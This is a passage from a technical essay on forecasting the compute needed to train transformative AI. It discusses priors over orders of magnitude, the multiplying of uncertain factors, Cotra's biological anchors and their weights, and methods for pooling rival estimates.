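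A forecaster could also spread the probability evenly over time. If the compute supply grew by one OOM a year for ten years and then by one OOM every four years, it would take 50 years to cross the whole 20-OOM range. An even spread over those years would give the lower ten OOMs 20% of the probability, whereas an even spread over OOMs would give them 50%. The two methods agree only if the supply grows by the same number of OOMs every year.

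Davidson faced a similar choice in Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates the chance of success from a record of failed attempts. According to Epoch AI, he considers three definitions of an attempt: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system, and a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years. The compute definition treats equal percentage increases alike, as the log-uniform distribution does. Davidson also finds severe problems with a standard calculation that starts by spreading probability evenly over the unknown chance that each attempt will succeed, and he replaces it with a more flexible family of distributions.

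R poses a further difficulty because it is a minimum. The defender in the debate about evolution accepted a log-uniform distribution both for the best one method can do and for the best any discoverable method can do. These can't both be even over the same range unless the methods all succeed at about the same level. If three independent methods each had a requirement spread evenly over orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the median of the lowest requirement would be about 10^27 FLOP, compared with 10^33 for a single method. Real methods have a lot in common, so the shift should be smaller, but a forecaster should decide whether the even spread describes one method or whichever of many methods needs the least compute.

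### Would a bell curve be better?

Another critic objected to spreading evolution's probability over the whole range. This critic argued that someone who thinks simulated evolution would take a certain amount of compute should centre a bell curve on that amount and put probability elsewhere only for competing methods. The critic thought the chance that evolution from scratch would work with only 10 to 100 simulated agents was far closer to zero than to 4%.

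The bell curve has to be over orders of magnitude, which makes the distribution over FLOP lognormal. An ordinary bell curve over FLOP wide enough to cover the range would give a large probability to negative amounts of compute. *Making better estimates with scarce information* also finds that lognormal distributions seem to describe highly variable quantities better than ordinary bell curves do.

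A bell curve centred on 10^33 FLOP with a standard deviation of 5.5 OOMs puts 90% of its probability between about 10^24 and 10^42 FLOP, as the even spread does. It gives the middle OOM about 7% instead of 5%, and the four OOMs from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP about 10% in total instead of 20%. A more confident forecaster who used a standard deviation of three OOMs would give those four only about 2%. The width of the curve therefore matters more than its shape, and the forecaster needs a reason for both the width and the centre. The even spread provides neither reason, because 10^33 is just the midpoint of its range and using it doesn't require believing that 10^33 is especially likely.

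The person who proposed the even spread agreed that a bell curve is right for evolution alone, and defended the even spread only as a first attempt at a distribution covering every method. A better approach would be to list the methods and give each its own bell curve, which is roughly what Cotra does. But the list may be incomplete, in which case the combined distribution leaves out the missing methods.

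A sensible compromise is to use bell curves for the methods people have studied and an even spread for the rest. If a forecaster reserves a fifth of the probability for unstudied methods and spreads it evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the lowest four orders of magnitude get at least 4% in total, however little the bell curves put there.

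## How do several uncertain factors multiply into a very wide range?

A forecaster who draws a bell curve over orders of magnitude has to justify its centre and width. One way is to break the compute requirement into factors that are easier to think about, such as how much computation the trained system does per second and how much practice it needs. The forecaster gives each factor a distribution and multiplies the factors. If they are independent, the result has a wider distribution than any single factor, and with enough factors it is roughly lognormal.

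### Why the uncertainties combine this way

If R is the product of n factors, R = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, then

log R = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log Xₙ.

With logarithms to base ten, each term is a number of orders of magnitude. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so if the factors have standard deviations of s₁, s₂ and so on in OOMs, the standard deviation of the product is

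s = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal if none of them dominates, whatever their individual distributions look like. Here the sum is log R, so R is approximately lognormal.

Suppose a requirement has four independent factors:

| Factor | Standard deviation (OOMs) | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 16% |
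| B | 2 | 4 | 64% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Product | 2.5 | 6.25 | 100% |

About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval for the product is about ±4.1 OOMs. The top of this interval is more than 100 million times the bottom. Combining the extremes of each factor would give an even wider range. If every factor were at the top of its own 90% interval, the product would be 7.4 OOMs above the median, but independent factors are rarely all high together.

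Squaring the standard deviations gives the widest factor a disproportionate effect on the total. If new research halved the standard deviation of B, the total would fall from 2.5 to 1.8 OOMs. Removing all uncertainty about D would lower it only to 2.45.

### Cotra's formula

For networks of roughly brain scale, Cotra used the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that modellers estimate from experiments. F × H is the compute used on one data point, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs.

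Cotra illustrates the formula with a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to become good at a new game, so she sets H at one hour. She assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the total is

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

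At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, this would have cost $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a network that learns video games.

Her central value of F for a transformative model is 10^16. She derives P from F by estimating how many FLOP a network does per parameter per second. Typical networks did between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and she expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, judging by human reaction times, speech and synapse firing. These ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central value of P is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

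She then divides the possible horizon lengths into three bands and spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude within each.

| Band | Range of H | Median H | Cotra's median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

The median horizon rises by six OOMs from the first band to the last, while the median requirement rises by seven. The extra OOM is probably due to rounding. Medians of 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would be evenly spaced, and the first and last could be rounded up or down. Epoch AI gives the first and last as 10^32 and 10^37. Putting the central values into the formula gives a somewhat higher figure for the short band, about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, but Cotra's medians come from full distributions for K and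 α as well.

### How long is the horizon?

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers everything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly networks learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Hand-written training methods had not come close to this in decades, so developers would probably have to train the ability to learn. Evolution selected for that ability in animals over generations that each lasted months or years. In training, it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two slightly different models learns better.

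However, developers have several ways to shorten the horizon. A person can reward a sensible step without waiting for its consequences, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also train a model on short pieces of reasoning and join them, or rely on skills learned in short tasks carrying over to long ones. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system played well with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

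Real training would mix several horizons, and their average, the effective horizon, is sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. Developers use a fraction q of the data on the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains on the next, and so on. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by five OOMs.

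Later research has not narrowed the range much. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers two ways to estimate H. One is to measure it by experiment, which is so difficult that even world-class teams have probably published wrong scaling exponents. The other is to reason about how long feedback takes on the task, which probably gives too high an answer. For example, someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback long before the year's results come in. Epoch tentatively concludes that the method can't give usable numbers for transformative AI, and leans towards shorter horizons. There is more support for the formula's general form. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that compute requirements in reinforcement learning still follow a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, but that the multiplier can vary a lot between environments.

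An even spread over all nine OOMs of H would have a standard deviation of 2.6 OOMs, enough to dominate most other factors. Within one of Cotra's three-OOM bands, the standard deviation is only 0.9 OOMs. Most of the uncertainty about H is therefore about which band is correct, and Cotra represents it by giving each band a weight.

### When the factors are related

If two factors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their product in OOMs is s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂. Positive correlation widens the range because the factors tend to be high or low together, and negative correlation narrows it. In the four-factor example, a correlation of 0.5 between A and B raises the total standard deviation from 2.5 to 2.9 OOMs, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 2.1. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation would be 3.6 OOMs and the 90% interval would widen from ±4.1 to ±6.0.

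Cotra's formula has links of both kinds. She gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 OOMs. If every simulated network keeps this ratio, F × P^0.8 is proportional to F^1.8, so an error of one OOM in F becomes an error of 1.8 OOMs in training compute. Independent errors of one OOM in F and P would typically produce an error of only 1.3 OOMs.

K and α should be negatively correlated. Researchers fit them to existing networks, so a higher α has to come with a lower K to match the same results. For example, suppose the data needed by a network with 10^11 parameters (roughly the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model) is well known. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 then multiplies the data needed by a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters by about five. If the forecaster doesn't lower K, the multiplier is about 800.

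The example is realistic, because DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which Epoch considers the most careful large-scale measurement for language, found an exponent of 1. A reader commenting on the Epoch post calculated that varying the exponent from 0.3 to 1.6 would change the compute requirement by about 15 OOMs. With K fixed, the formula gives a change of about 19 OOMs. If K is adjusted to match networks of 10^11 parameters, the change is about 4.5 OOMs. A forecaster who treats K and α as independent can therefore greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

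### Running the calculation

Distributions of different shapes rarely multiply into a neat formula, so modellers usually combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain factor, and specify any correlations between factors.
2. Draw one random value for each factor.
3. Put those values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 100,000.
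5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the central 90% of them give the 90% interval.
6. To estimate P(R ≤ C(t)), count the share of results at or below the compute available in year t.

Random error is easy to control by taking more draws. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability of 20% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But more draws can't correct a badly chosen distribution. Some critics also deny that multiplying guesses can produce knowledge at all.

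Although Cotra's simulation multiplies factors, the width of her distributions partly reflects a direct judgement about the total uncertainty. In an online discussion of her draft, she said she had aimed for roughly ±5 OOMs of uncertainty in training compute around each anchor, and had then divided it between model size and scaling behaviour. She called this division fairly arbitrary.

A well-known use of the method comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. Researchers usually gave each factor a single value. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this treats every factor as if it were known exactly, and makes the galaxy's apparent emptiness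 look far more surprising than it is.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an invented example in which the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of having none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But if a simulation draws each factor at random, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, because several low draws can easily make the product tiny.

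When Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to the Drake equation, using their own estimates of the scientific uncertainty, they found a 52% probability that the expected number of civilisations is below one. Much of that probability comes from their uncertainty about one factor, the rate at which life begins, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, the probability was still 41%.

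The result was not lognormal, because seven factors were too few to smooth out the two-peaked distribution for the origin of life. Similarly, if a broad, flat distribution for horizon length dominates the other factors in compute requirements, a lognormal only roughly approximates the total, and the simulated results are a better guide to the tails.

### Why the mean and the median differ so much

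In the simulation of the Drake equation, the mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32. The compute requirement has a similar problem. For a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of s OOMs,

mean ÷ median = e^((s ln 10)² / 2), or about 10^(1.15 s²).

| Standard deviation (OOMs) | Mean ÷ median | Probability that R is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 72% |
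| 1 | 14 | 88% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 98.9% |
| 2.5 | 16 million | 99.8% |

As with the log-uniform distribution, the few highest values pull the mean far above the median.

Suppose a forecaster with a spread of two OOMs dated TAI to the year when the compute supply reaches the mean requirement. By that year, the modeled probability that the compute is affordable would already be almost 99%. The median and other percentiles are also easier to estimate by simulation than the mean. With the same spread, half of the mean comes from the highest one in 500,000 outcomes, and a simulation with 100,000 draws will usually contain none of these.

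The difference also affects what counts as a "best guess" for each factor. If the factors are independent and lognormal, multiplying their medians gives the median of the product, and multiplying their means gives its mean. A forecaster who uses medians for some factors and means for others gets neither the median nor the mean of the product.

### Multiplying quantities and multiplying probabilities

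Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast look very confident. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less by 2043. It multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary events, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The first five cover algorithms (60%), training that is faster than human learning (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). These multiply to 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and economic depression, and they reduce the total to 0.4%.

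The 16% reflects uncertainty about compute, though it concerns the cost of running the AI rather than training it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and give an 80% probability that human-level AI will need an amount within four OOMs of this. They think running an AI at the brain's level would have cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware, so the cost would have to fall by about five OOMs. They expect at most two of these to come from better hardware, so the AI would have to use about three OOMs less computation than the brain. A bell curve with 80% of its probability within four OOMs of the brain's level has a standard deviation of 3.1 OOMs. It puts about 17% of its probability at three or more OOMs below the brain, close to their 16%.

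Their estimate of the brain's compute is five or six orders of magnitude above Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes about one operation each time a synapse fires. They cite research in which it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one cortical neuron. They also argue that a neuron computes each time it "decides" whether to fire, perhaps 100 times a second, while Cotra counts only the times it fires, about once a second.

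But they think Cotra's assumptions about training data are much too severe, and that the compute in a single human lifetime is probably the right guide. At their estimate of the brain's compute per second, 10^9 seconds of experience would take 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, less than her median for even the short-horizon band. Two large disagreements in opposite directions can mostly cancel when the factors are multiplied.

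Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had advised Cotra on her report, challenged the estimate for the brain in an online exchange. He read it as implying that reproducing the visual cortex would take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, and he objected that computers already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. He also doubted that a synapse's complexity shows how much useful computation it does, since its many proteins have other functions. Sanders replied that he and his co-author did not think AI would have to simulate neurons precisely, and that he could be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat.

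Christiano also found the spread too narrow, because it has to cover uncertainty about both how much useful computation the brain does and how efficient artificial algorithms will be compared with it. Plausible estimates of the brain's useful computation already differed from theirs by more than three OOMs, and he thought thousandfold improvements over 20 years were common in software. If each source independently had a standard deviation of three OOMs, the combined standard deviation would be 4.2 OOMs, and the 80% interval would be ±5.4 OOMs instead of ±4. This criticism seems right, although widening the interval this way would by itself raise the 17% only to 24%.

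Moving the centre has a larger effect. If the estimate for the brain were two OOMs lower, the 17% would become 37%. But that would raise the overall forecast only from 0.4% to about 0.9%, and even certainty about running costs would raise it only to 2.5%. The forecast is low mainly because it multiplies ten probabilities, a method that the two authors call "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend it by arguing that their steps are generic enough to cover alternative routes, and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

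Christiano compared this to saying that the sum of five bell-curve quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above its average, because each quantity has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its own. The same error is possible with the four-factor example. The chance that all four factors are below their medians is about 6%, but the product has a 50% chance of being below its own median, because a low value for one factor can offset a high value for another.

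Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities, and that the figures for wars and pandemics are the chances of avoiding a delay beyond 2043, not the chances of avoiding the events themselves. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if every event is necessary. Christiano's objection is stronger for the technical steps, where success is a matter of degree. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need, and more capable AI can do useful work with worse robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a range of compute needs when they estimate chip production, but they still reduce each step to a separate pass or fail before multiplying. Comparing R with C(t) avoids this for compute, because a surplus in one factor can offset a shortfall in another before the forecaster applies the threshold.

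## How are rival estimates combined into one distribution?

Multiplying factors produces a distribution for one theory of how developers would train a transformative model. A forecaster with several theories, and no way to tell which is right, can combine them in a mixture, which is a weighted sum of their distributions:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x).

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability density for the compute requirement if theory i is right, and wᵢ is the probability that it is right. The weights add up to one. To simulate a mixture, a program picks a theory at random according to the weights, draws a value from that theory's distribution, and repeats. Cumulative probabilities combine in the same way:

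P(R ≤ c) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(R ≤ c).

Statisticians also call this calculation linear pooling when the distributions come from different experts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that it is equivalent to model averaging, in which each weight is the probability of a model.

### Rival theories and repeated measurements

Independent measurements of the same quantity should be combined by multiplying their probability densities, not by averaging the densities in a mixture. For example, one laboratory might estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, while another independently estimates 10^17, with a standard deviation of two. A forecaster who trusts both error estimates should multiply the two densities and rescale the result so that it sums to one. If both densities are bell curves on a log scale, the combined centre is the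 average of the two centres, each weighted by one over its variance. The result is about 10^15.4 FLOP/s with a standard deviation of 0.9 orders of magnitude, which is narrower than either estimate because two measurements contain more information than one.

One reviewer of Cotra's draft argued that she should have done something similar, because all her anchors estimate the same quantity and a weighted sum does not account for the expectation that they should agree. The reviewer conceded that multiplying two distant curves can put the peak where both are low. The reviewer wanted her to look for a single framework that would reconcile the estimates, rather than apply the formula mechanically. Such a framework might model the training of a network together with the search for a good design.

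Other readers answered that the anchors are conflicting hypotheses. This seems right. The long-horizon and short-horizon curves describe what Cotra would believe if long horizons were or were not necessary for training. Both hypotheses cannot be true, so it makes no sense to settle on a value between them. A unified framework could still be useful if it gave forecasters better reasons for choosing between the hypotheses.

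### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra defines each weight as the probability that the *minimum* compute requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. Adding the weights from the lowest-compute anchor up to a given anchor therefore gives the probability that the given anchor, or something requiring less compute, would work.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight | This or cheaper |
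|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
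| Long-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback in months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.

She started at the high end of the range, giving a 90% probability that human-level AI would need no more computation than evolution used. This was partly because AI systems already recognised objects and controlled movement with vastly less computation than it took to evolve those abilities. Developers could also improve on evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. She thought 75% was also defensible, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

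She assigned 80% probability to the long-horizon network anchor or those requiring less compute. The long-horizon anchor assumes that developers use familiar kinds of network and find no shortcuts for teaching long-term skills, so she regarded it as a cautious default. It could fail if training methods got stuck before finding a good network, or if the network had to be far larger than a brain, but she saw no strong reason to expect either. Subtracting 80% from 90% leaves 10% for the evolution anchor.

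Among the anchors that required less compute, she favoured the medium-horizon network. She thought that if training would naturally need feedback over several months, shortcuts were more likely to shorten that period by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. She still gave the short-horizon network a 20% weight, because most of what a model needs to learn might come from human feedback and skills learned on short tasks. Several researchers had also told her that learning to predict what happens next could account for most of the compute used in training.

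She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because AI systems need many more examples than people do, and because companies could already afford much of the compute in its range but had not produced TAI. The genome anchor got 10%. She doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network, although the genome's size might instead indicate how much long-horizon training a normal network needs. She had some evidence against this second interpretation. If the genome's size determined how much compute learning to learn takes, her video-game network would have cost less than $3 million to train instead of $200 million, but nobody had managed to train one. The long-horizon network got the remaining 15%.

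Cotra considers how she divides the 90% among the anchors more debatable, and more dependent on personal intuition, than the 90% itself. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short-horizon network and 20% to the long-horizon one, but her report has these two figures the other way around.

### Calculating the probability at one level of compute

To show how the weights work, the table treats each anchor as a bell curve over orders of magnitude (OOMs), centred on Cotra's median, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. About 90% of each curve lies within five OOMs of its centre, roughly the uncertainty she was aiming for. Her own curves are less regular, so the results are approximate. Each contribution is the anchor's weight multiplied by the probability in the preceding column.

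| Anchor | Weight | At most 10^30 FLOP, if the anchor is right | Contribution (points) | At most 10^35 FLOP, if the anchor is right | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 75% | 3.7 | 99% | 5.0 |
| Short-horizon | 20% | 37% | 7.4 | 91% | 18.2 |
| Genome | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 69% | 6.9 |
| Medium-horizon | 30% | 7% | 2.0 | 57% | 17.1 |
| Long-horizon | 15% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 16% | 2.4 |
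| Evolution | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0 | 2% | 0.2 |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 14.4 | | 49.8 |

The total at 10^35 FLOP is close to the 50% in Cotra's own distribution. The total at 10^30 is probably higher than hers, because she reduced the probability of amounts of compute that developers had already tried or could easily afford.

The weights matter much more at 10^30 than at 10^35. If all six anchors had equal weights of 15%, the probability at 10^35 would still be 50%, but the probability at 10^30 would rise from 14% to 20%. If a forecaster instead treated the three network anchors as versions of one idea and gave equal weights to the resulting four ideas, the probabilities would be 51% at 10^35 and 23% at 10^30. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the hypotheses.

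Because the total probability at 10^30 is so small, even an anchor with a small weight can be important. The lifetime anchor has one-sixth of the medium-horizon network's weight but contributes nearly twice as much to it. The lifetime anchor therefore deserves more attention in forecasts of the next few years than its 5% weight suggests.

### How much of the width comes from disagreement?

Let mᵢ be the centre of anchor i in orders of magnitude, sᵢ its standard deviation, and m the weighted average of the centres. The variance of the mixture is

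s² = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The sum on the left is the average uncertainty within the anchors. The sum on the right measures how far apart they are.

The 10% for "none of these" has no definite location, so the calculation leaves it out and divides the other weights by 0.9. The average centre is then about 10^34.5 FLOP. With the bell curves used above, the variance within anchors is 9 and the variance between them is 11.9, so disagreement between anchors accounts for 57% of the total variance. The overall standard deviation is 4.6 OOMs.

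The share of the variance that comes from disagreement between anchors depends on the width of the individual curves. It would be 75% if each curve had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (OOMs), but only 32% if each had a standard deviation of five. Disagreement accounts for more than half of the variance as long as each curve's standard deviation is below about 3.5 OOMs.

Halving the uncertainty within every anchor would reduce the overall standard deviation from 4.6 to 3.8 OOMs. Learning which anchor is right, and nothing else, would reduce it to 3. The lifetime and evolution anchors together have only a sixth of the weight, but they account for 59% of the variance due to disagreement between anchors because they are so far from the centre.

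### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The main alternative to a mixture is logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the densities after raising each one to the power of its weight:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The symbol ∝ means that the forecaster rescales the result so that the total probability is one. With two equal weights, the result is the rescaled geometric mean of the densities, whereas a mixture is their arithmetic mean.

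Suppose a forecaster considers only the lifetime and evolution anchors, centred on 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP, and gives them equal weights. Each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The table also includes the product of the two densities, which would be appropriate for independent measurements.

| Method | Shape | Standard deviation (OOMs) | P(R ≤ 10^30) | P(10^34 ≤ R ≤ 10^35) |
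|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Peaks near 10^28 and 10^41 | 7.2 | 37% | 1.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | One peak at 10^34.5 | 3.0 | 7% | 13% |
| Product | One peak at 10^34.5 | 2.1 | 2% | 19% |

All three have a median of 10^34.5 FLOP, but the mixture gives a large chance that a relatively small training run would be enough. The logarithmic pool mostly removes this possibility and favours an amount that is unlikely under either anchor. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) explains that pools that multiply densities tend to be more concentrated than mixtures and closer to having a single peak.

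The six anchors in Cotra's full mixture may not produce six visible peaks. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width produce separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which is six OOMs for curves with a standard deviation of three OOMs. Neighbouring anchors in the table of medians are at most 3.5 OOMs apart, so curves of that width merge into one broad hump.

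Logarithmic pooling is more useful when experts have seen different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and another the second, and neither found the monster. Each gives a probability of 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. A mixture gives the third bed only 49.98%, although the two searches together make it almost certain that the monster is there. A logarithmic pool gives that bed about 95%. The anchors differ from these experts because the evolution anchor's low probability for 10^28 FLOP is an assumption about one possible world rather than a conclusion from evidence against that value.

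The logarithmic pool also has the technical fault that its result can depend on how outcomes are grouped. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which two experts assign three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and of 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%, so the last two outcomes total 25%. But if the forecaster merges those two outcomes before pooling, the experts' probabilities for the merged outcome are 40% and 25%, and the pool gives it 32%. A compute forecast could therefore depend on whether someone pools probabilities for single orders of magnitude or for wider ranges, whereas a mixture gives the same answer either way.

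Linear pooling fails another test, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). Updating each expert's beliefs on new data and then pooling them gives a different result from pooling first and updating afterwards. No pooling formula can pass both tests. But when the forecaster is combining a mixture of hypotheses, updating the weights as well removes the discrepancy. Suppose the lifetime and evolution anchors start with weights of 50% each, and new evidence rules out amounts of compute that contain 30% of the lifetime distribution and almost none of the evolution distribution. That leaves 35 points for the lifetime anchor and about 50 for the evolution anchor, so their new weights are about 41% and 59%. Cotra took similar losses into account when she chose her weights.

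Multiplying densities without weights that add up to one also makes the result depend on the scale. The product in the table uses densities over orders of magnitude. Multiplying densities over FLOP instead lowers the median from 10^34.5 to about 10^24 FLOP, far below both anchors, because each density over FLOP contains a factor of 1/x and the product includes that factor twice. A forecaster who really had two independent measurements would need to divide out the shared starting assumption once.

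*Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) proposes a way to join statistical models that share a quantity. According to the paper, the choice of pooling method is particularly important when the models disagree, and models in substantial conflict should not be joined at all. Cotra's anchors conflict substantially, but she has to combine them because she needs a probability for each year. It is probably best to publish the mixture along with its components, as she did, so that readers can see where the probability comes from.

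### Are the anchors independent?

The formula for a mixture uses only each hypothesis's probability and prediction, so it doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent. Independence does matter, however, when someone treats six overlapping curves as six separate pieces of evidence. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, point out that the estimate of the brain's computation affects every anchor. Estimates of that computation range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the Carlsmith study that Cotra relied on.

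The lifetime, genome and network anchors all start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Even the evolution anchor uses a similar conversion from synapses to FLOP, since Cotra estimates that a nematode with about 7,500 synapses does 10^4 FLOP/s.

Spreading the weight over several anchors gives little protection from an error in the conversion, since the error moves them all in the same direction. If the true conversion were ten times as high as assumed, the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors would each rise by one order of magnitude. The network anchors would rise by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, because a larger network also needs more data. In the bell-curve version of the mixture, the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough would fall from 50% to 37%.

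The anchors also share assumptions about training. The genome and network anchors use the same relationship between parameters and data. The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors, which together have 35% of the weight, all assume that a transformative model needs some ability that evolution selected for over many generations, such as learning new skills efficiently. If developers found that short tasks were enough to teach this ability, all three anchors would become less likely, and a forecaster who lowered only the long-horizon network's weight would be underreacting.

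### Criticism of the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt set out to develop forecaster Nuño Sempere's objection that the evolution anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environments in which animals evolved. They could not find a reliable way to decide how much detail such a simulation would need, so they instead collected existing criticisms and estimated their effects.

| Criticism | Effect on the estimate of 10^41 FLOP |
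|---|---|
| It omits a simple simulated environment | Adds between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible |
| It omits the physical processes on Earth, estimated from the planet's energy supply | Raises it to 10^45 |
| It omits the molecules in organisms and their surroundings | Raises it to 10^60 |
| Human evolution may have been unusually lucky | Raises it by between zero and six OOMs |
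| It omits the search through possible brain designs | Raises it by an unknown amount |
| Evolution is an inefficient way to search | Lowers it by an unknown amount, or justifies a lower weight |

The lowest figure comes from running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years, and the next from doing the same with a computer that simulates the atmosphere. Both figures cover only one machine for the whole planet. In Cotra's estimate, nervous systems do about 10^25 FLOP in each second of evolution. Using the same amount again to simulate the environment would provide one Minecraft-level computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, and would only double the total. But if each of the 10^21 creatures needed its own Minecraft-level surroundings, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. How much Sempere's objection matters therefore depends on whether creatures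 can share a fairly simple world.

The molecular estimate is much less persuasive. It assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assigns one FLOP per second to each atom. Ahuja and Schmidt note that one FLOP is almost certainly too little for an atom, that the factor of a million is unexplained, and that many of the atoms were irrelevant to intelligence.

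The estimate of 10^45 FLOP comes from the AI researcher Ege Erdil. He starts with the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then makes large deductions because real systems are much less efficient than this limit and most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with the energy that a human body or brain uses per FLOP, which gives the upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

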